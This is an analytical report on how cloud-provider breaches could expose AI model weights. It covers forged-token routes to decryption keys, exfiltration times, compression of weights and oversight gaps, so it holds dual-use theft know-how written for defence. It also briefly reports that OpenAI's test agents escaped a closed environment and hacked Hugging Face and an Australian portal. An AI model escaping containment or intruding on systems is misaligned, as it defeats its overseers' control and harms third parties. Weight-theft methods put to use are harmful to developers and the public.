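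Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, has argued the opposite. In September 2025 he asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft for gross negligence in security. His main example was a 2024 ransomware attack on the hospital company Ascension, in which the intruders exploited RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still accepted by default. Microsoft answered that RC4 made up less than 0.1% of its traffic, and that switching it off abruptly would break customers' systems.

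Microsoft and its critics mainly disagree about what to measure. Microsoft measures how much of its activity is secure, and that has improved a great deal. Its critics look at the part that is still insecure, because intruders go there. The critics' measure is better for judging defence against a state-backed group that can spend months searching. Both of the original breaches, and the flaw Mollema found, depended on something old that Microsoft had mostly stopped using.

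It also matters who finds the weaknesses. Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard itself, but outsiders found Storm-0558 and exposed all three of the July 2025 problems. Outside discoveries are partly a good sign, since Microsoft pays researchers to look for flaws and, according to its November 2025 report, awarded $17 million for those they reported. But Microsoft most needs to find a flaw first when it exposes nearly every customer.

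Microsoft is now trying to do that with AI. Its July 2026 report describes a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, login settings and network together, looking for weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so it raises few false alarms, but that figure does not measure how many flaws it missed.

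## How a breach of a cloud provider could reach model weights

An intruder who broke into a cloud provider as Storm-0558 or Midnight Blizzard did would not automatically reach the AI models in its data centres. Their access would depend largely on what the provider does with the models. A provider that only rents out machines has little reason to handle the weights. One that sells access to a model from its own platform has to run a copy, and one that holds rights to the model may give copies to its staff. In each case, stealing the weights would also mean moving far more data than either group is known to have taken from mailboxes.

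### Three ways to host a model

A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider installs its own software on them. The weights are on the provider's disks and in its processors' memory, but the developer decides which people and programs may read them. The provider controls the building, the hardware and the software that divides machines among customers. It often also supplies the identity service that the developer's staff use to log in.

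A provider can also serve a model from its own platform. A bank using the model, for example, sends its prompts to the provider, which runs the model and returns the answers. The provider's software has to load the weights, and its engineers have to maintain that software, so the provider makes many of the decisions about access to the weights.

In a partnership, a contract gives the cloud provider rights to the model itself, for instance to build it into the provider's own products. The provider's engineers may then have good reasons to copy the weights, read the code that runs them and exchange technical documents with the developer. A provider that owns shares in the developer still needs a contract that grants it access to the weights.

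### Who hosts OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft plays all three roles for OpenAI. The two companies amended their agreement in April 2026. According to matching statements from both, Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that this end date holds however far the technology advances.

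The previous version of the agreement was more specific about weights. OpenAI said that version let Microsoft keep its rights to model weights, model architecture and the code that runs the models. The new licence probably covers weights too, since a licence to a model would be of little use without them.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, so its servers have to load the weights. Microsoft's right to the weights does not prove that its staff have copies on their own systems. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Some of that $10 billion may be OpenAI's revenue share rather than rent for machines.

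OpenAI now also uses Microsoft's competitors. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in summer 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models* described an earlier $38 billion cloud contract between OpenAI and Amazon, from November 2025. It also reported that Amazon announced in April 2026 that it would soon offer OpenAI's models to its customers. According to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*, Amazon and Microsoft both took part in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round.

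| Provider | Rents machines to OpenAI | Serves OpenAI's models | Rights and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, as primary cloud partner | Yes | Licence through 2032; major shareholder |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, announced in April 2026 | Shareholder |
| Google | Yes | Permitted since April 2026 | None announced |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also relies on outside providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies whose machines process them. It discusses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Besides renting computing power to Anthropic, Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own platforms.

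Google develops its Gemini models and runs its own cloud, so it does not have to trust an outside host with them. A breach of that cloud, however, could threaten both Google's models and those of its customers.

### From the login system to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. Intruders had already used most of them against other targets. The report gives the Storm-0558 breach as an example of a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches an organisation through a service the organisation relies on.

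The weaknesses in the two Microsoft breaches would have different value to a thief depending on the provider's role:

| Weakness | Provider rents out machines | Provider serves the model | Provider is a partner | Next barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Could open the developer's storage | Opens the weights only if it imitates the service or its operators | Could imitate an engineer with access to a copy | A separate login system, and decryption keys outside the provider's control |
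| Forgotten tenant or application | An old program of the developer's may still read the storage | An old internal program may still reach the platform | An old research program may still read a copy | An interface that uses the weights without revealing them |
| Secrets in email | Storage keys sent to support staff | Operators' passwords | The same, plus technical knowledge about the model | Credentials that expire quickly and work only from approved machines |
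| Stolen source code | Reveals flaws in the provider's software | Reveals how the platform loads weights | May include the code that runs the model | Confidential computing, and code without embedded secrets |
| Acquired company's laptop | Opens the corporate network | Opens the corporate network | Could expose research copies, if the corporate network can reach them | Separation of corporate and production systems |

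A forged identity is especially dangerous when a developer rents storage from a cloud provider. Suppose the developer keeps an encrypted file of model weights there, and an intruder can forge a token for the developer's administrator. The intruder can use the token to download the file, but needs the decryption key to read it. The developer keeps that key in the cloud provider's key service. If the key service accepts tokens from the same identity provider as the storage service, the intruder can forge another token and get the key too.

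Encryption helps against this intruder only if access to the key doesn't depend on the provider's login system. The developer could, for example, keep the key in a hardware security module on its own premises.

Nobody has shown publicly that Storm-0558's key worked on the systems that control Azure's storage and machines. The Entra ID flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in 2025 would have brought an attacker closer to controlling those systems, because it could have given the attacker administrator rights over almost any organisation's tenant.

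A forged token is less useful against a provider that serves the model. Storm-0558 could read State Department officials' mail with forged tokens because the officials were entitled to read it. A customer of a model service is entitled only to the model's answers, so a thief who impersonates a customer gets only answers. To reach the weights, the thief would have to impersonate the provider's own service or one of the engineers who run it.

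Midnight Blizzard's method needs no signing key, so more intruders could attempt it. For example, a researcher might register an application to copy half-trained models to a second data centre. If the application keeps its permission to read and decrypt the files after the project ends, an intruder who obtains its credential can download and decrypt them.

RAND warned about such leftovers, including files from training and copies a researcher meant to be temporary. It also cited a breach of the Sands hotel company that resembled Midnight Blizzard's breach of Microsoft. The intruders entered through a poorly protected test server, took a senior engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

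The next barrier against a forgotten application is an interface that lets programs use the weights without reading them. For instance, a program that adapts a model to a new task can send inputs and corrections and receive results without opening the file. RAND recommended such interfaces even for authorised staff. It acknowledged that many existing ways of working are incompatible with them, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work have full access to the weights.

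Stolen email could contain a working password or storage key, as it did for some of Microsoft's customers. RAND cited a survey in which 62% of employees shared passwords by text message or email. A developer could easily share a password or key this way when asking its provider's support staff about a failing group of machines.

An intruder in a partner's mailboxes may find the email itself valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND considers this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation can pass some of it on. An intruder could copy it from email just as Midnight Blizzard copied executives' mail, without having to move a large file or get past a special interface.

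Source code would help a thief more slowly, by showing where to look for flaws. A thief who had a model's weights but not the code that runs it would probably just need more time to use them, because, according to RAND, the structure of the weights may reveal the model's design.

A laptop like the one that let Storm-0558 into Microsoft's corporate network would not by itself give an attacker access to weights on a separate production network. That separation can fail, as Microsoft suspects it did with its signing key. But a signing key is about two kilobytes, and the weights of a large model can be a billion times bigger, so they are much less likely to cross between the networks without anyone noticing.

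### Weights that the provider cannot read

A processor normally needs the weights in readable form to run a model. With confidential computing, that readable copy stays in protected memory. A common design works like this:

1. The developer stores the encrypted weights with the provider.
2. A protected processor starts the program that runs the model and produces a signed statement of exactly which program it has started.
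3. The developer's key service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the program is an approved one.
4. The processor decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the program sends out only the model's answers.

An intruder with a forged administrator token could copy the encrypted file and start new machines, but a machine running the intruder's own program would not receive the key. RAND wanted a stricter version, in which the protected hardware generates the key itself and never releases it.

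The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use with AI models, and the protection available for AI processors did not cover physical attacks. Microsoft has since moved most of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing, so the technique can work in a large cloud. This is only weak evidence that it would work for AI models, which may run across many processors at once and need much more memory than a signing program.

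Confidential computing also creates a new target. Somebody has to approve each new version of the program, usually by signing it, and an intruder who gets a malicious version approved will receive the weights. RAND noted that attackers had repeatedly stolen or abused the keys Microsoft uses to sign its software.

The LessWrong post claims that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its provider. That is too strong for login systems, because with a good design, a breach of the provider's login system alone would not release the key. The claim is more convincing for hardware, because the machines are in the provider's buildings and the developer has to trust anyone with physical access to them.

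### How long the copying would take

The size of model weights gives them some protection that emails and signing keys lack. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored as a two-byte number, would have 2.1 terabytes of weights. Copying them would take a thief about 4.7 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 19 days at 10 megabits a second.

Emails take up far less space than model weights. If the 60,000 messages that Storm-0558 took from the State Department averaged 100 kilobytes, they totaled 6 gigabytes, which would take 80 minutes to transfer at the slower speed.

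Still, both groups had access to mail for about six weeks or more, long enough to copy the whole model. Copying 2.1 terabytes in six weeks would take a steady 4.6 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream.

The thief may not need all 2.1 terabytes either. RAND advised defenders to assume that a thief would keep only four bits of each parameter, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model further, to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of performance, then trained it briefly to repair the damage. A company compressing a model for everyday use would find that training too much trouble, but a thief would be willing to do it.

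| Copy of the example model | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | Steady speed needed to finish in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 2.1 terabytes | 4.7 hours | 19 days | 4.6 megabits a second |
| Four bits per parameter | 525 gigabytes | 1.2 hours | 4.9 days | 1.2 megabits a second |
| A sixteenth of the original | 131 gigabytes | 18 minutes | 1.2 days | 0.3 megabits a second |

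Brown and colleagues think that model weights may be compressible by a factor of 100, and that larger models may be easier to compress. But they ran their main tests on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether a trillion-parameter model could be compressed as much.

A shorter transfer also gives defenders fewer chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so a transfer that lasts *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 2% chance of detection per day, shortening the transfer from 19 days to 1.2 raises the thief's chance of success from about 68% to about 98%. In practice the daily chance isn't fixed, because a thief who sends data faster is easier to spot. It can also be very low, as Microsoft's failure to notice Storm-0558 suggests.

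### Limiting what leaves the data centre

The size of model weights is a much stronger defence when outbound data is capped. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. RAND proposed using hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to cap outbound data at around 5% of the weights' size per year. An intruder who used a forged administrator's token to change settings could not remove a cap set by the cables themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also relies on a physical limit, because such a limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

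For the 2.1-terabyte model, RAND's cap would allow 105 gigabytes a year, or about 12 gigabytes in six weeks, so an intruder could take less than 1% of the original weights in that time. A copy a sixteenth of the size would take about 15 months to remove, and one a hundredth of the size about ten weeks. RAND advised defenders to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. With a limit ten times lower, removing the smallest copy would take about two years.

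The cap has to apply to all data leaving the machines that hold the weights. If it covers only the data centre's connection to the internet, an intruder could copy the weights over fast internal lines to another tenant's machines in the same cloud and run the model there.

A strict cap also limits how many people can use the model. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 30 kilobytes a day, so 105 gigabytes a year would be enough for about 9,600 users. Popular services have many millions of users, and pictures or video would reach the cap much faster.

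This trade-off helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to ordinary users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for other controls where a model is not much larger than the output it has to send. Compressing the answers would help, because text compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a design in which a weaker model writes the text for users, and the most capable model only answers short questions from the weaker one.

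Anthropic already restricts outbound data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The paper recommends that a server send a message only in reply to an incoming request, which would stop an intruder inside from starting an upload. A developer that rents its machines needs its provider's cooperation to physically cap outbound data, because the provider owns the cables.

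### RAND's security levels

RAND sorted its recommendations into five security levels, each intended to stop stronger attackers than the one below. In 2024 they had these consequences for cloud hosting:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires of the host |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud data centres are acceptable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted, with keys in a key management system |
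| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A cloud network only for sensitive data, no machines shared with other organisations, and no access to weights for outside services |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | At least a separate room, hardware caps on outbound data, and confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that can run the model but never release the weights |

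SL4 is meant to stop attackers like Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard, and either might count as an SL5 threat if its government made stealing model weights a top priority. RAND suspected that a cloud provider's standard service could not meet SL4, though a more specialised service might.

Even SL3 is hard to meet when a cloud provider serves the model from its own platform. If outside services are not allowed to access the weights, the developer has to treat the provider as part of its own organisation for security purposes. The provider's engineers, old applications and login systems would then have to meet the same standard as the developer's.

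RAND also wanted developers to keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places. Commercial demand works against this, because each new provider that serves a model needs at least one copy. If each of three hosts independently has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%.

These levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has turned parts of that goal into detailed requirements, but this is not evidence that any data centre meets them.

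### How far the two breaches resemble a theft of weights

Nobody has reported that either group reached model weights, and in January 2024 Microsoft said it had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had accessed its AI systems. Both groups stole email, which is unusually easy to steal with a false identity because Exchange Online lets people read their messages from anywhere, and a download to an unfamiliar computer is often legitimate. But hardly anyone needs to download the weights of a closed model, so a host can refuse nearly all such requests and treat each exception as an emergency until two or three people have approved it.

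The comparison is strongest for the login system. Even a developer that runs its own systems very well can depend on login tokens that another company signs. One identity provider can serve thousands of organisations, so a single failure may expose developers that have nothing else in common. RAND cited the 2022 breach of Okta, another company that manages logins, which gave intruders access to 366 companies.

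Access mistakes in cloud storage can also expose as much data as a model's weights contain. In 2023, according to RAND, Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public because an Azure access token granted wider permissions than intended. The data was about 18 times the size of the example model and included backups of employees' computers, with passwords and keys. The exposure does not mean that anyone copied all the data, but an intruder could have read it without defeating the login system.

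A theft of weights would also be harder to repair than either breach. After those breaches, Microsoft disabled a key and its customers changed their passwords, but a developer cannot disable a stolen model. The thief can keep running it on any suitable machines, even if the developer protects its next model better.

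## What governments and AI developers require of the companies that host models

If spies stole model weights through an American cloud provider today, the provider would do most of the investigating. The FBI could look for the thieves and CISA could help the victims, but no US agency is responsible for working out how the provider failed and publishing its findings. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this until January 2025. The government has not finished much of what the board asked it to do about cloud providers, and the promises AI developers have published mostly don't cover attackers like the two groups that broke into Microsoft.

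### The end of the Board

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quoted a memo in which the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, said the aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources". A spokesperson added that the department would no longer tolerate committees whose agendas undermined national security, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. Neither Huffman nor the spokesperson named anything specific the Board had done wrong.

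The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had breached at least nine telecommunications companies. A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the review was at an early stage and that the Board had needed a few years to work out how to run investigations. Another former member expected that any successors would have to start from scratch.

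Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accused the president of trying to fill the Board with loyalists and said he feared the Salt Typhoon work would be delayed. The committee's Republican chairman, Mark Green, replied that the department's new leaders should be free to decide the Board's future, whether by appointing new members, changing its structure or finding a better way to examine intrusions. His argument was fair in January 2025, and the memo invited dismissed members to reapply.

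The Cyber Safety Review Board has become weaker since, because the Department of Homeland Security left its seats empty. Four senators asked for the Board's return in May 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). That September, Greene wrote in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) that the administration had kept the executive order that created the Board but still had not appointed anyone. It appears that nobody had been appointed by late 2026.

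Jeff Greene led the team that drafted that order and later sat on the Board, so his support for reviving it is less informative than his criticism of its design. The Board reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, and many companies saw it as part of CISA. During the Salt Typhoon response, victims worried that whatever they told CISA would reach the Board, and Greene spent much of his time assuring them that it would not. A review body can therefore make companies more guarded during an incident, when the government most needs their help.

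Greene suggests starting a review only after an incident is over, giving the Board limited power to compel cooperation, and moving its staff elsewhere, perhaps to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. In November 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reported the departure of that office's head, who had clashed with other officials over AI security.

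### Who would investigate now

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. OpenAI disclosed the breach and investigated it with Hugging Face and outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

In an article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They also wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and the company's conduct. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened his own inquiry.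 A senator can demand answers in public but has no standing staff of forensic specialists.

In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a permanent federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks. According to Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. Like the Cyber Safety Review Board, it would not assign legal fault.

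Markey's bill would fix two of the old Board's weaknesses, because the president could not empty the new board by dismissing an advisory committee and companies could not refuse to testify. But he wrote the bill for attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. The closest parallel to Storm-0558 would be human spies using a forged token to steal weights. The bill also lets the new board study weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and it could investigate such a theft only if it treated the theft as one of those weaknesses. The bill had poor prospects because Republicans controlled both chambers when Markey introduced it.

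The White House has preferred voluntary cooperation. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a 2 June 2026 order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber abilities before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Its framework for developers concerns what the models can do, so a developer could cooperate fully while storing the weights with a poorly secured host.

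### What became of the Board's recommendations to government

Greene notes that staff at the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, spend the time between accidents tracking whether anyone has carried out their recommendations. The Cyber Safety Review Board no longer has members to do this. Four of its requests bear most directly on companies that host models:

| What the Board asked for | Position by late 2026 |
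|---|---|
| CISA checks each year which protections the major cloud providers use, and publishes the results | CISA planned a system in which providers would attest to their own practices; it does not seem to have published any results |
| Providers report all suspected state-backed attacks on their systems | Still largely voluntary; a narrower legal duty awaits a final rule |
| FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, holds special reviews in high-impact cases | No such review of a large provider seems to be public; FedRAMP began redesigning its whole process in 2025 |
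| NIST adds the risks of cloud login systems to its main catalogue of security controls | NIST's August 2025 update dealt mainly with software updates; its separate guidance on tokens was still a draft that December |

The yearly check would have been the most useful of these to AI developers. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted CISA to say publicly if a provider refused to answer. A developer choosing a host could then have compared how Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle protect their signing keys, instead of relying on each company's sales staff.

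CISA's April 2024 plan was weaker. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), CISA intended to bring the major providers together to agree on practices, and then have them regularly "attest and demonstrate alignment". These attestations would be only as reliable as each provider's knowledge of its own systems.

CISA also has fewer people to do such work. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, reported that about 1,000 workers had left. Their departure doesn't prove that staffing stopped the yearly checks, but examining the login systems of several of the world's largest companies takes scarce specialists.

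The FedRAMP recommendations addressed a different weakness, in which a cloud service may win approval when few agencies use it and then become essential to the whole government without another review. The Board wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old approvals in order of importance and to bring in federal security experts for the special reviews, whose findings could affect whether a service kept its approval. This could have given the government leverage over Microsoft, though few officials would withdraw approval from a service that most agencies depend on.

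FedRAMP's redesign, called 20x, relies more on automated evidence that providers supply continuously. This evidence should reveal a setting that changes after approval, but it is less suited to revealing a missing comparison in a provider's own code, because it covers only what somebody thought to check.

### The reporting rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, before either breach. CISA published proposed rules in April 2024 but missed both the legal deadline for the final version, October 2025, and its own later target of September 2026. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that none of its duties apply until the final version takes effect. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*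 (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date.

The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. A company would have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and send supplemental reports as it learned more. Poireault (2026), in *US*, adds that CISA could subpoena information and that companies would have to preserve records.

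Under the rule, Microsoft would probably have had to report Midnight Blizzard by 15 January 2024, three days after detecting the breach and four days before its public statement. The Storm-0558 deadline is less certain, because it depends on when Microsoft reasonably believed that it had a substantial incident. If that was 19 June 2023, when the State Department confirmed the intrusion, the report would have been due on 22 June. Microsoft did not discover the role of its stolen key until 26 June and was reluctant to share data with CISA before it was sure of the cause, but under the rule it could not have delayed the report for that reason.

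The duty to send supplemental reports might also have required Microsoft to tell CISA in autumn 2023 that it had no crash dump containing the key. Customers might not have learned this, because the reports go to the government.

The proposed rule is narrower than the Board's request. The Board wanted providers to report every suspected state-backed attack on their infrastructure and corporate systems. The proposed rule covers only incidents that actually jeopardize a system or its data and have a substantial effect. A provider that saw Russian intelligence guessing passwords in its test tenants, and believed that every guess had failed, would not have to report it. Yet another provider could use that warning to check its own test tenants.

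A theft of weights from a host would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The harder case is an intrusion of unknown extent, as when Microsoft could not establish what else Storm-0558 had taken in 2021. A host in that position might not believe it had lost weights, and so might report the intrusion without mentioning them.

Until the rule takes effect, companies can largely decide whom they tell and how. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that in June its agents had breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. Johnson reports that Australia's prime minister said OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox.

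The government could also write reporting duties into its contracts, as the Board suggested. It proposed contracting rules on incident reporting in 2023, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) said that officials expected final versions in September 2026. Such terms would bind a provider only in its dealings with the government, so an AI developer that rents the same provider's machines would need reporting terms in its own contract.

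### What developers promise about weights

The large AI companies publish frameworks that say how they will protect their most dangerous models. The companies revise these often, and the versions below all date from 2025:

| Framework | Attackers it is meant to stop | Outside hosts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025, third safety level | Most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate espionage teams; not states that target the company specifically, and not sophisticated insiders | Anthropic has to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment | Anthropic, with a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures |
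| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No named class | No separate terms | Outside auditors, for security controls |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on what the model can do | No separate terms; Google runs its own cloud | Mainly Google |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Written for Microsoft's own models | Microsoft's internal auditors and directors |

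Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard are state groups that choose specific targets. Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly excluded such groups from the threats it covered when they target the company specifically, and Microsoft's standard for high-risk models did not cover them either. Only the highest security level in Google's range clearly covers them. RAND designed that level to stop most operations by leading state groups. Google reserves it for models that could largely automate AI research, and recommends it for the whole industry.

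The companies are at least candid about these limits. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states, so any company that promised to would have overpromised. Microsoft wrote that protecting critical-risk models needed further work and would probably involve physical bandwidth limits, much like the caps RAND had proposed.

Anthropic's sentence about partners is the most direct commitment on hosting, but Anthropic can satisfy it by documenting how a partner meets a standard, without testing whether the partner does. If a host told Anthropic that it had removed every old application with access to the storage, Anthropic could record this and satisfy the policy. The host would still need to know that its list of applications was complete, which Microsoft did not know about its own tenants in 2023.

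Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and the LessWrong post about its security argues that this has to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the machines. Read literally, the promise would then be very hard to keep, because such a team could use the provider's own engineers and physical access. The promise could also be read as covering ordinary industrial spies but not a conspiracy by the host's management. I think the second reading is closer to what Anthropic meant, but a policy this important should be unambiguous.

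OpenAI's use of outside auditors provides stronger verification than the others do, but its value for hosted weights depends on which systems the auditors may inspect. An audit of OpenAI's offices and software would provide little information about Azure's internal login system, which OpenAI has no right to let auditors inspect unless Microsoft agrees.

### Laws that reach the host

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the developer. A company that provides one of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. If the company rents that infrastructure, it is still responsible for its security, so it has a reason to demand security terms from the owner.

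The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developers expect, which leaves them some room to decide whether to include foreign intelligence services. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it.

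A developer can report only what it knows, and in the Storm-0558 breach most customers learned of the intrusion from their provider or the authorities. Another European law, the NIS2 directive, partly fills this gap by regulating cloud providers directly. Providers must give national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive applies to cloud services in general and sets no special standard for model weights.

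California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also addresses developers. It requires the largest ones to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. The law would therefore not require a developer to report a spy agency that copied a model and quietly studied it, which is what groups like Storm-0558 or Midnight Blizzard would most likely do if they targeted weights.

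### The developer's bargaining position

Few legal requirements for hosts deal specifically with model weights, so developers have to get protection by contract. Many are in a weak position to negotiate it. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, sells access to them, owns part of the company and builds competing products. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell its models, and Google's Gemini competes with them.

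Customers normally discipline a supplier by threatening to leave, but a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of scarce processors can't switch providers in a month, and its software may be adapted to one provider's chips. If the host is also a shareholder, the developer may hesitate to complain publicly because it will need the host's money in the next funding round. The host can also reasonably refuse an inspection because the same systems hold other customers' data.

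Even the Commerce Department, a large federal customer, received only part of the logs it asked for in 2023. A developer that waits until after a theft to ask for logs could expect a similar result.

But Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which brought in about 11% of its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Few customers have that much leverage over a cloud provider. If thieves copy a model, a host that owns shares in the developer loses sales, and its stake loses value. These interests should motivate the host to maintain good security, but Microsoft also had strong commercial reasons to protect its signing keys and still stopped replacing them.

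OpenAI has gained bargaining power by adding Amazon and Google as hosts, but each extra copy of the weights adds risk. If each host starts with a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, competition between three hosts would have to cut each one's risk by two-thirds, to about 0.67%, just to match the risk of using one, which is a lot to expect from a negotiation.

A strong argument for depending on large providers is that developers could not defend themselves as well alone. Microsoft had followed Storm-0558 for years before the breach and could mount a vast repair effort after it. A developer with a few thousand employees has nothing comparable, and if it built its own data centres, it would also have to build or buy a login system, guard the buildings and watch for intruders around the clock.

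I think that argument is decisive for a small developer. It is less convincing for the few that hold the most valuable weights, because a provider's size helps it respond to an attack more than it helps it avoid one. Microsoft's size also meant that it had millions of unused tenants it could lose track of, and that attackers could use one signing key against thousands of organisations. A developer can keep much of the benefit and avoid some of the danger by renting the provider's machines but keeping the decryption keys outside its login system.

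The Board recommended that customers receive logs of all access to their data, including access by the provider itself. Hosting contracts could also require such logs for model weights. A developer could then see when a host's engineer or an old internal program read the files, and raise an alarm much as the State Department did with its mailboxes. The logs would not expose a host determined to hide its own access, but they would help against intruders who had deceived the host.
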